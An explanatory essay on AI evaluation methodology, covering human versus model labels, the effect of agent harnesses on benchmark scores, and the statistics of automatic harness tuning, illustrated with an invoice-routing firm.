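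The oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* needed 46.5 minutes per case at $500 an hour, or nearly $390 a case. Even a model that cost a dollar per case would be hundreds of times cheaper. Each case involved a patient history of some 55,000 characters, and a multiple-choice question would take far less work. Invoices are also quicker to label, but at five minutes each, an accountant would still need about a month of full-time work to label all 2,000 of the firm's invoices, and would have to relabel many of them if the payment policy changed.

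Proponents also point out that a model doesn't get tired and tends to apply the same standard to the last invoice as to the first. In one person's test, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced its own original label for 1,398 of 1,400 construction specifications. This consistency makes a benchmark repeatable, but a consistent labeller can also repeat its mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a study in which two small model graders gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

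For some buyers, agreement with the expensive model is the actual goal. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, give the example of a lawyer who wants to find the contracts that relate to a particular law. Running the best model on every contract would cost too much, so a cheap model answers first and passes the contracts it is unsure about to the expensive one, which they call the oracle. They define accuracy by the oracle's answers:

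accuracy = records on which the system's answer equals the oracle's ÷ all records

The user sets a target for agreement with the oracle, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk of missing it. The method, BARGAIN, has the oracle label a sample and uses those labels to decide how confident the cheap model must be to keep a record. The other records go to the oracle and count as matches, so the cheap model can fall below the target on the records it keeps. If 1,000 of the firm's 2,000 invoices went to the oracle, the cheap model could disagree with it on 200 of the other 1,000 and the system would still reach 90%.

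Defining the correct answer as the expensive model's output makes sense for a firm that already relies on that model and only wants the same output for less money. The firm already tolerates any mistakes the model makes. But this definition doesn't help a firm that doesn't yet know whether the expensive model is good enough.

### The argument that wrong labels leave rankings intact

Naser and colleagues accept that some of ERI's reference answers may be wrong. They argue that the benchmark compares models with each other, and that systematic errors affect all models equally, so the ranking stays the same.

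They support this in three ways. First, the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions came from several companies, and they say these models share no training pipeline, although OpenAI supplied at least one model for each role. Second, all three of the strongest models scored at least 4 out of 5 against the reference on 68.8% of the items, which would be unlikely if many references were wrong. Third, those models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of items. They treat this figure as an upper limit on false references, reasoning that strong models would contradict a false reference and lose marks. But it can't include errors that the strong models share with the reference, because answers with those errors would earn high marks.

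Yuan and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose a fraction *K* of the items is faulty, and two systems match the given answers equally often on those items. Then the faulty items add the same amount to both scores, and the gap on the sound items is

gap on sound items = observed gap ÷ (1 − *K*)

Dividing by 1 − *K* can't change which system is ahead. If 5% of the firm's labels are wrong and two routers agree with the labels 90% and 86% of the time, the gap on the correctly labelled invoices is 4.2 points instead of 4. Under the same assumption, *K* also cancels out of the significance test, so the wrong labels don't make the ranking less certain.

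The comparison depends on the two routers matching the faulty answers equally often. If the first matches many more of them than the second, it can score higher on agreement and still be less accurate, like the firm's retuned system in the earlier example.

### The case for human labels

The firm wants to pay the invoices it owes and stop the ones it doesn't, and imitating the largest model is only a means to that end. If that model makes the mistake from the earlier $45,000 example and approves an invoice that procurement should have reviewed, a router that correctly stops the invoice loses a point. An accountant who knows the current policy would have labelled the invoice "query".

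Experts also carry responsibility for their answers. An accountant can explain a label to an auditor, and a manager who knows more can overrule the accountant. Naser and colleagues warn against using ERI scores to certify safety or compliance, because engineering practice requires a person to take professional responsibility for a design. They plan a smaller, expert-verified set of items.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) takes a similar view. Three models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the committee expected more than 90%. When another model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from the committee's. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better at both the exam and the grading. The paper's point about accountability would still apply, because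 a litigant can appeal against a judge's reasoning but can't hold a model to account.

An accountant's mistakes are also less likely to match those of the tested systems, and so less likely to favour one system over another.

Human labels have to come from people who did the labelling task, though, not from the firm's old payment records. Those records are free and show what real accountants did, but an invoice may have been paid because the supplier threatened to stop deliveries. Unell and colleagues similarly decided against treating each patient's actual treatment as the right answer, because doctors also consider patients' wishes, which drugs are available and their hospital's own rules. If experts copy labels from a chatbot, the firm pays for human labels but gets a model's. Unell and colleagues banned their oncologists from using AI, and enforced the ban with time-tracking software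 and screenshots.

### What human labels get wrong

Experts disagree more than people expect. Two oncologists labelled the same 11 cases in *CancerGUIDE* and agreed on 7. Two of the four disagreements were about whether the patient's past care had followed the guidelines, one was about what a labeller could assume about the patient's history, and one came from a mistake about the tumour's stage. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a precise rate of disagreement. Clearer instructions settled the dispute about assumptions, and discussion corrected the staging error. Without a second labeller, the assumption and the error would both have gone into the benchmark unnoticed.

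Other mistakes survive for years because nobody rechecks published answers. Land and Bikel found one in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written by people. Two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the official total for 30 days is 150 instead of 240. A later multiple-choice version copied the mistake and didn't offer 240 as an option. Models can introduce such errors too. When a model added wrong options to an MMLU-Pro question about a hawk's falling prey, the correct distance of 209.1 metres ended up among them and 198.7 became the official answer. JudgeBench, a test of model graders, then inherited the error.

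*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) questions whether human annotations are still reliable enough to serve as ground truth, and notes that graders trained on them inherit their biases and inconsistencies. This is a good reason to have two people label difficult items and settle their differences, but little reason to prefer a model's labels, since its errors are harder to notice if nobody with the relevant expertise has checked them.

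### When a program can settle the matter

Executable checks remove the need to choose between model and human labels when the right result follows from a rule or leaves a trace that software can inspect. A program can check that an invoice's lines add up to its total, that the supplier exists and that nobody has paid the same invoice before. For engineering calculations, ERI's software tries to extract the number, check its units and compare it with any limits stated in the question. ERI uses a marking scheme for constraints that the software can't turn into a simple test.

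Somebody still has to write the checks, and the checks can also be wrong. Land and Bikel describe a JavaScript task that asks for two counts. The code labelled correct passed its tests even though a quirk of the language makes it return only the second count, while the code labelled incorrect returned both. Checks on form are particularly easy to pass without doing the task. In one set of 112 items, programs checked whether responses obeyed instructions such as a formatting rule, and the audit flagged 23 of the labels as probably wrong. In cases like these, one response may follow the instruction literally while another serves its purpose better.

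Many workflow deliverables contain a part that no program can judge. Software can check that a contract review mentions every clause, count the causes listed in a fault diagnosis, and verify the address and invoice number in any email the invoice router sends to a supplier. A person or a model must decide whether the review picked out the clause that will cost the client money, whether the engineer ruled out the most likely cause, and whether the email asks the right question.

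## How much of a score belongs to the harness

Changing the harness can move a model's score by ten points or more, as it did for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Those gaps were unusually wide, so the invoice firm can't use them to decide whether to spend next month improving its harness or trying other models. It would need to know how much scores usually vary between harnesses and how much they vary between models.

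### The claim that the harness matters more

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. They limit this claim to leading models of similar ability on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery. They accept that the choice of model will decide the result if one model is far more capable than the rest.

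Their explanation comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. A model receives only the context that the harness builds, so it has information from earlier steps only if the harness passes it on. It can correct a failed action only if the harness reports the failure. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view the harness determines what happens after a mistake.

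Some of Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from public scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of two other models. Morph, which sells WarpGrep, runs the leaderboard these figures come from. Different teams also built the harnesses with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment.

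### Three models in three harnesses

The experiment used a crossed design and ran each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt, passed on raw error messages and never retried failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failures. The full harness also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

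| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A variance decomposition splits each score in such a table into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The overall average here is 58.1. GPT-5.4 averages 59.0 across the harnesses, so its model effect is 0.9. The full harness averages 63.2 across the models, so its harness effect is 5.1. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts 64.1 for GPT-5.4 in the full harness. It scored 63.5, so the interaction is −0.6, which means the full harness helps GPT-5.4 slightly less than it helps the three models on average. Squaring the effects of each kind and averaging them over the nine combinations gives each kind's contribution to the total variance. The harness accounts for 88%, the model for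 3%, and the interaction for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the same table differently, by comparing average variances. For a single model, the variance across harnesses averages 18.48 squared points, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models within a single harness (2.37). But Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that the interaction enters both averages equally, so which average is larger depends only on the model and harness effects. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the interaction to the harness when they state their thesis. That's hard to justify, because if a harness happens to suit one model, the firm would lose the benefit by replacing either of them.

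The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. Their three models scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a coding leaderboard, so large differences between models were unlikely. They built the harnesses to differ, and few firms would deploy the minimal one. They don't expect the same ratio everywhere. They also admit that "comparable" models have no clear definition yet, since the leaderboard scores used to match them depend on harnesses too.

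The paper counts six reversals out of a possible nine, where a reversal means that two models swap places between two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues consider two kinds of model comparison valid. In a locked protocol, the evaluator freezes the harness and claims a ranking only for that harness. In a factorial (crossed) protocol, the evaluator reports how much scores vary with each factor and how often the ranking changes. The smallest factorial version has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grading throughout. It needn't be expensive, as their own 1,800 attempts cost $216.

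Either way, they want every published score to come with a Harness Card. The card has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. For the invoice router, it would specify how many supplier lookups the model may make, what happens when a lookup fails, and whether anything checks the answer before the run ends. The card for their full harness includes a context limit of 32,000 tokens and three attempts at a failed tool call.

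A card lets others repeat a test, and it would show if one model had far more retries than another in a comparison. But if two harnesses differ in ten ways, the card can't show which difference caused a gap in scores. It also doesn't stop a vendor from trying many harnesses and publishing the one that makes its model look best, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

### Harness-Bench: ten models in seven harnesses

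Harness-Bench is a better guide for the invoice firm because it tests office and technical workflows in harnesses people actually use. In the October 2026 version, Yao and colleagues ran 300 tasks, 26 of which involve images or other media. The figures below are for the other 274, which they ran once with each of ten models in each of seven harnesses.

Programs, rather than a model, grade the final files and records. Each task has three to seven separately scored parts, and a serious violation, such as disclosing sensitive data, reduces the whole score to zero. In one task, the agent collects documents from participants. A revised résumé replaces an older one, but the accompanying declaration remains valid. In the Hermes harness, GPT-5.6 Luna saved only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. The same model kept both documents in the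 Goose harness.

For nine of the ten models, mean scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The gap for Qwen3.8-27B was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. This was partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, or trying to open text files with Goose's image reader. Other models made similar mistakes but switched to the command line, which could read the files. Goose offered all the models the same tools, which suggests that recovery from errors depends at least partly on the model.

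The gaps look different if only complete work counts. The full-credit rate is the share of tasks on which a system passes every part and breaks no safety rule. GLM-5.3 had a full-credit rate of 35.8% in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, a gap of 13.5 points, although its mean scores in the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A firm that has to finish incomplete work by hand would care much more about the gap in full-credit rates.

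Stronger models' mean scores tended to vary less across harnesses. The rank correlation between a model's average score and its spread across harnesses was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Full-credit rates did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its full-credit rate ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes.

### The answer depends on who is in the table

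The same decomposition works on Harness-Bench's 70 mean scores. Each combination ran only once, so the interaction can't be separated from chance, and the last column contains both.

| Included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Gemma and Qwen | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the harness Nanobot | 45% | 4% | 51% |

With all ten models included, the variance between models is nearly five times the variance due to the harness (27.3 versus 5.9 squared points). Most of that gap comes from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which average 57 and 53 points, while the other eight average between 66 and 71. Without those two, the variance between models falls to 1.9 and the variance due to the harness falls to 1.7, so the model and the harness have almost equal shares.

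The remaining harness effect comes mostly from Nanobot, which does worse than the other six harnesses with most models. Without it, the harness accounts for only 4%. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, instead of Nanobot lowers the model's share to 10% and raises the harness's to 33%. So, as Zhang and colleagues predict, the harness can matter more than the model if the models are similar enough. But choosing similar models reduces the variance between them, which makes the prediction partly true by construction.

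A study of very unequal models found the opposite. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. This doesn't contradict the thesis, which excludes such unequal models, but it does apply to a buyer considering a small, cheap model.

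### Which reversals are real?

Model rankings also change between harnesses within Harness-Bench. GLM-5.3 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenCode (70.3 to 67.1) but lower in Goose (68.0 to 69.6). If the firm tested both models in only one of these harnesses, its choice of harness would determine which model scored higher.

Neither lead is secure, though. For the differences between two systems that Yao and colleagues examined most closely, the 95% intervals extend about 3.5 points either way, more than either lead. The swing from one lead to the other is 5 points, and by the same standard its interval would also extend about 5 points either way. With ten models and seven harnesses, there are 945 such comparisons, so a few swings this large would turn up by chance.

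Those intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they can't show how much each score would change if the same system ran the same tasks again. Measuring that takes repeated runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore reran unchanged systems as a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning an unchanged system.

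If reruns changed as many outcomes on Harness-Bench, and each changed outcome switched between zero and full marks, each mean score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. This noise could explain roughly two-thirds of the interaction among the eight stronger models. Harness-Bench gives partial credit, so the true share is probably smaller, but unlikely to be negligible.

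Liu and Han also ran four models on a larger set of about 445 tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored 0.2 points apart, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 8 to 13 points between their minimal and full harnesses, but mini-SWE-agent is also minimal. A harness with few features can evidently work well if it does the basics properly, so that gap shouldn't be taken as typical of finished products.

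*MedicalHarness* separates the effect of chance from the interaction between model and harness. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as searching patient histories and resolving insurance denials. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Repeated runs differed this much partly because each of the four kinds of task had only 23 to 32 examples. On the patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variance.

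Much of the harness's effect was on whether the agent answered at all. On calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared answer rates with scores on the questions that an agent answered in every harness. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, those scores differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points. An engineer who finds a large gap in answer rates should look for timeouts and lost answers before rewriting the instructions.

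Some interactions between model and harness are far too large to be chance. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each system four times on every task. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long contexts, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash 87.0 to 50.7 in the Codex harness but lost 12.7 to 29.0 in the Pi harness. On 45 software repairs, MiniMax did worse in Codex than in Pi, so the best harness for a model on one kind of task may be a poor choice on another.

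They also found a failure that a check for completed runs would miss. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Codex and Pi. Nearly all its runs in those two harnesses ended normally and left something for the grader to examine. In 40% of the Pi runs, the model's private reasoning described an action it was about to take, but the model then took no action and wrote no reply. Those runs scored only slightly worse than the other Pi runs, so this fault can't explain most of the gap.

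Even a large interaction may not carry over to other tasks or settings. Qwen3.8-27B got its best Harness-Bench score in OpenCode, but in Liu and Han's larger set of repairs it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In that test, a length limit often cut off Qwen's replies, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue.

### Does it pay to match the harness to the model?

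The firm could try several harnesses and keep the best one for its model. To test this strategy, Yao and colleagues divided the tasks into five groups, used four to choose a harness for each model, and measured the result on the fifth. Each group served once as the test set, and they repeated the procedure 20 times with different divisions. They kept tasks with the same grading template in the same group, so that a harness couldn't be chosen for its score on near-copies of the test tasks. For comparison, they chose a single harness for all ten models in the same way.

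Choosing a template separately for each model, instead of using a shared one, raised the full-credit rate by 2.53 points under one definition of the shared template and by 2.73 points under another. The mean score fell by 0.14 points under the first definition and rose by 0.14 points under the second.

The published averages suggest why the two results differ. If the firm picked the harness with the highest mean score for each model, the average over the ten models would be 1.1 points higher than if it used OpenCode for all of them. Almost none of that gain appeared on held-out tasks, so it was probably mostly luck. The same calculation for full credit gives a gain of 3.0 points, and most of it remained on held-out tasks. All three GPT-5.6 models completed 4 to 6 percentage points more of the tasks in OpenClaw than in OpenCode, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did better in OpenCode. The pattern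 is more likely to be real because the GPT models all showed the same preference.

A gain of 2.6 points is about seven more finished tasks out of 274. That is worth having if testing a few harnesses is cheap, but the firm shouldn't expect a different harness to greatly improve a model that already works. The exception is a bad mismatch, such as Qwen in Goose, which a small trial would have revealed.

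Costs vary more across harnesses than scores do. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that harnesses differed by at most 8 points in pass rate but up to 40-fold in token costs. On Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished fewer tasks in Nanobot than in OpenClaw and cost almost three times as much to run. If two harnesses' scores are too close to separate, the firm can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

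### More tasks or more harnesses?

An evaluator who wants a more trustworthy ranking of models will usually add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show that this helps only up to a point. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including those of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and estimated how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, a benchmark's reliability for ranking models would be

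reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *I* / *h*)

where *M* is the variance between models, *I* is the variance from the interaction of model and harness, and *h* is the number of harnesses. If *M* and *I* are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, and three harnesses give 0.75. On the benchmarks they studied, unlimited tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1.

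Estimated reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so individual estimates are rough. For ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, because the interaction between model and harness is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. This second case applies to the invoice firm if it tests the exact systems it might deploy. If it is choosing a model to build on for the next few years, during which it may replace the harness several times, it should run its two or three best candidates in more than one harness, and each combination more than once.

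## Whether gains from harness tuning carry over to new tasks

So far the firm has only chosen among ready-made harnesses. On Harness-Bench, choosing a harness separately for each model still raised the full-credit rate by about 2.6 points on held-out tasks. The firm could also have software rewrite its harness. A program that can edit every prompt, tool and check has many more ways to improve the router, but also to overfit it to the invoices used to tune it.

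### How automatic tuning works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, put a coding agent in charge of the edits. The agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the model inside the harness never changes. For the invoice router, the loop would look like this:

1. Run the current harness on the tuning invoices and score the results.
2. Save the harness's code, its scores and its traces, which are full records of prompts, tool calls and answers.
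3. Let the coding agent read these files, along with those of every earlier version, and work out why some runs failed.
4. Have the agent write a new version, perhaps one that looks up the purchase order before the supplier.
5. Check that the new version runs, score it on the same invoices, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best version and test it on held-out invoices.

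A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In a text-classification test, the median candidate scored 34.6% when the agent saw only code and scores, 50.0% when it could also read the traces, and 34.9% when it got summaries instead of the traces. Unlike a score, a trace might show why the router failed, for example because it opened the wrong supplier's record.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes each edit to the harness easier to check. It keeps the prompt, tools, memory and other parts in separate files. After each round, one agent reports why each task passed or failed. A second agent edits the files and predicts which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break. The next round tests those predictions, and the loop undoes edits that didn't work.

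The agent correctly predicted 51% of the tasks that started to pass after the edits, but only 11% of those that started to fail. Random guessing would have caught about 11% and 5%, respectively. An engineer who approves edits based on the agent's explanations would therefore miss most of the new failures.

### Gains on the tasks used for tuning

Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a harness that began with a single command-line tool. Ten rounds of tuning on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. But the 77.0% comes from the same tasks used to tune the harness.

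The tuned harness, without further changes, solved 75.6% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The original harness solved 75.2%, or two fewer tasks. The tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens, a useful reduction, but the pass rates give no real evidence that the improvement carried over.

The results with other models look better. The tuned harness raised scores by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings, 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 10.1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The harness therefore helps more than one model, but these runs used the same 89 tasks, and a note explaining how to solve a particular task would help any model that reads it. The tuned harness contains such a file of notes, and adding only that file to the original harness raised the score to 75.3%. One of the file's 12 lessons is about cancelling queued jobs, and Terminal-Bench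 has a task on cancelling unfinished jobs.

Lee and colleagues tested transfer more directly. On test items the coding agent never saw, from three text-classification datasets, their harness scored 48.6% and the best hand-designed harness scored 40.9%. On nine datasets not used in the search, the lead over the same hand-designed harness shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9. In mathematics, they tuned a harness that looks up similar solved problems, then tested it on 200 new problems with five models, four of which had not been used in tuning. Scores averaged 4.7 points higher than with no lookup. Ordinary keyword search raised scores by 3.4 points, so tuning added only 1.3.

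For Terminal-Bench 2, they searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks, as Lin and colleagues did. They justify this by saying that the benchmark is small and expensive, that a split would leave too little to learn from, and that other teams tune on it too. They also checked the harness code for text copied from particular tasks. That check would catch a memorised filename, but not a rule that looks general and happens to help with a few tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. One run of 89 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be luck even without tuning to the test.

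### How picking a winner inflates its score

As the firm's 20 versions showed earlier, a search can raise the best score even if none of its edits do anything. If the harnesses are equally good and chance affects each score independently, then on average

best score ≈ true score + *c* × standard error

where *c* depends on the number of candidates. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.32 for 60. With 50 tasks and a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. The best of 20 harnesses would look about 13 points better than it is, with a score near 73%.

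This inflation is smaller when every harness runs the same tasks. Suppose that every harness passes 20 of the 50 tasks, fails 10, and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 20. The true pass rate is still 60%, but only the last 20 tasks can make one harness score higher than another, so the standard error is √(20 × 0.25) / 50, or 4.5 points. The best of 20 harnesses would then score about 8 points too high. Running every task several times and averaging the results would reduce this further.

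If a harness suits these 50 tasks better than it suits most other tasks, repeated runs won't reveal this. It will score high each time the firm reruns the same tasks, but not on new ones.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the 7.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 could be luck. With 89 tasks and a pass rate of 69.7%, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the best of ten equally good harnesses would appear to gain 7.5 points if chance affected each independently. That would cover the whole gain, but it is an upper limit because the harnesses were tested on the same tasks and Lin and colleagues ran each task at least twice. If coin-flip tasks were as common as in the example above, two runs per task would reduce the inflation to about 3.6 points. The remaining 3.7 points could come from a better harness or from a closer fit to the 89 tasks.

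### Spending the same budget on more attempts

Tuning also takes many runs, which could be used in simpler ways. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to use five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts in the original harness and keeps one. Sequential refinement lets the model revise its previous attempt. Harness evolution is the tuning loop of Lin and colleagues, which produces one harness for all tasks. Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

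The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a method solved with one answer per task, and pass@5 is the share it solved at least once in five attempts. "With tests" means the method could use the benchmark's own tests for feedback and to select its result.

| Method | Pass@1, no tests | Pass@1, with tests | Pass@5, with tests |
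|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The most striking result, the gap between 82.0 and 69.7, exaggerates the case against tuning. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick a successful attempt whenever there was one among the five, while harness evolution used them to pick the harness, which then had a single attempt at each task. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, the gap falls from 12.3 points to 3.0.

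The invoice firm's situation matches neither column, because it has labels for its tuning invoices but not for new ones. It could tune the harness with those labels and then make one attempt per invoice, or it could make five attempts in the original harness and let the model choose among them. The nearest figures are 69.7 for tuning and 72.3 for parallel sampling, and the 69.7 was measured on the same tasks used for tuning. Parallel sampling therefore looks at least as good, but the firm would have to pay for five attempts on every invoice, while a tuned harness needs only one.

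These scores are averages of two runs, and small differences mean little. With the same harness and tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's starting score was 59.4 in one set of runs and 56.9 in the other. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, harness evolution with tests still reached 73.6, compared with 88.7 for parallel sampling.

### What 34 held-out tasks can show

Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing among the tuned harnesses and 34 for the final test. The average score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. They conclude that harness evolution generalises poorly and overfits its tuning tasks.

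The test was too small to establish whether gains from harness tuning carry over to new tasks. With 34 tasks and a pass rate of 63.2%, a single score has a standard error of 8.3 points, and the difference between two harnesses is usually about as uncertain. Three models with two runs each provide six comparisons. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 8.3 / √6, or 3.4 points. A real gain would then have to be about 9.5 points for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. That is more than Lin and colleagues gained on the tasks they tuned on, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement of 4 points.

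The gain was also small to begin with. On the full set of 89 tasks, with tests, harness evolution had improved on the original harness by 2.1 points, and 34 tasks are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from zero. The 10 validation tasks were also a weak basis for choosing a harness, since each counted for 10 points of the score.

The edits Wang and colleagues describe don't look much like overfitting because they give general advice, such as producing the deliverable early and copying fragile files before changing them. That advice may have been redundant for models this strong. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks a model can solve, which would leave little for a better harness to fix. The flat result is good evidence against a large general gain on this benchmark, but it leaves open whether small gains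 carry over.

### Changing the harness for each task

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, where they let the model rewrite its harness while it played. They compared this with a fixed harness on the 25 public games, allowing 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, increases of about 80%. Opus improved on 19 games and got worse on four. Its average gain is almost five times the standard error across games, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

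Much of the gain came from small tools that the models wrote for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading symbols on the screen. When it could change only its notes, it was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and won the game in 256 actions. On EdgeBench, another benchmark of long games, rewriting the harness improved scores by about 11%.

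The model tailors its tools to the symbols and rules of one game, and nobody tested whether those tools help elsewhere. The games also give frequent, detailed feedback, so the model can quickly tell whether a new tool works, whereas an invoice router usually gets no feedback until a supplier complains.

In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested changing the harness for each task on professional work, without using correct answers. They argue that a harness fixed in advance often doesn't suit new kinds of task. For each task, an agent proposes two edited harnesses, runs the task in both, compares the results with an ordinary run, and combines the edits that seemed to help. It also keeps a library of lessons for later tasks. Scores rose by up to 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of office-style tasks, and by up to 4.5 points on JobBench, a set of longer professional jobs.

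However, each task took at least four runs instead of one, and the main comparisons don't include a baseline that picks the best of four ordinary attempts. The default editor was Claude Opus 4.8, while GLM-5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash did the tasks, so some of the gain may come from a different model's help. But Xu and colleagues also report improvements when one model did both jobs.

### Two benchmarks that keep their test tasks hidden

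Two benchmarks measure how well a model can tune a harness, and both score the tuned harness on tasks withheld from that model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about documents, web research, command-line work and general assistance. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers search, office work and general agent tasks.

| | HarnessOpt-Bench | Evo-Bench |
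|---|---|---|
| Tasks for finding faults | 17 to 49 per benchmark, with traces | 160, with traces |
| Tasks for choosing a version | Another 36 to 98, total score only | The same 160 |
| Held-out tasks | 36 to 99 per benchmark | 448 |
| Search limit | Four full passes over each visible set | 20 rounds |
| Repetition | Two searches, three final attempts per task | One search, mostly one final attempt |
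| Task selection | Existing benchmark tasks | Tasks that respond to harness changes |

HarnessOpt-Bench protects better against overfitting than Evo-Bench does, because the tuning model sees only a total score for the validation tasks that decide between versions. Without their traces, it can't tailor an edit to any one of them. Evo-Bench has far more held-out tasks, but its task selection makes harness tuning look more useful than it would be on ordinary work. Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidate tasks in 12 harnesses, dropped those on which better harnesses didn't do better, and favoured those on which better harnesses helped most. This makes tuning models easier to compare, but the size of the gains won't carry over to work that hasn't been selected this way, such as a firm's invoices.

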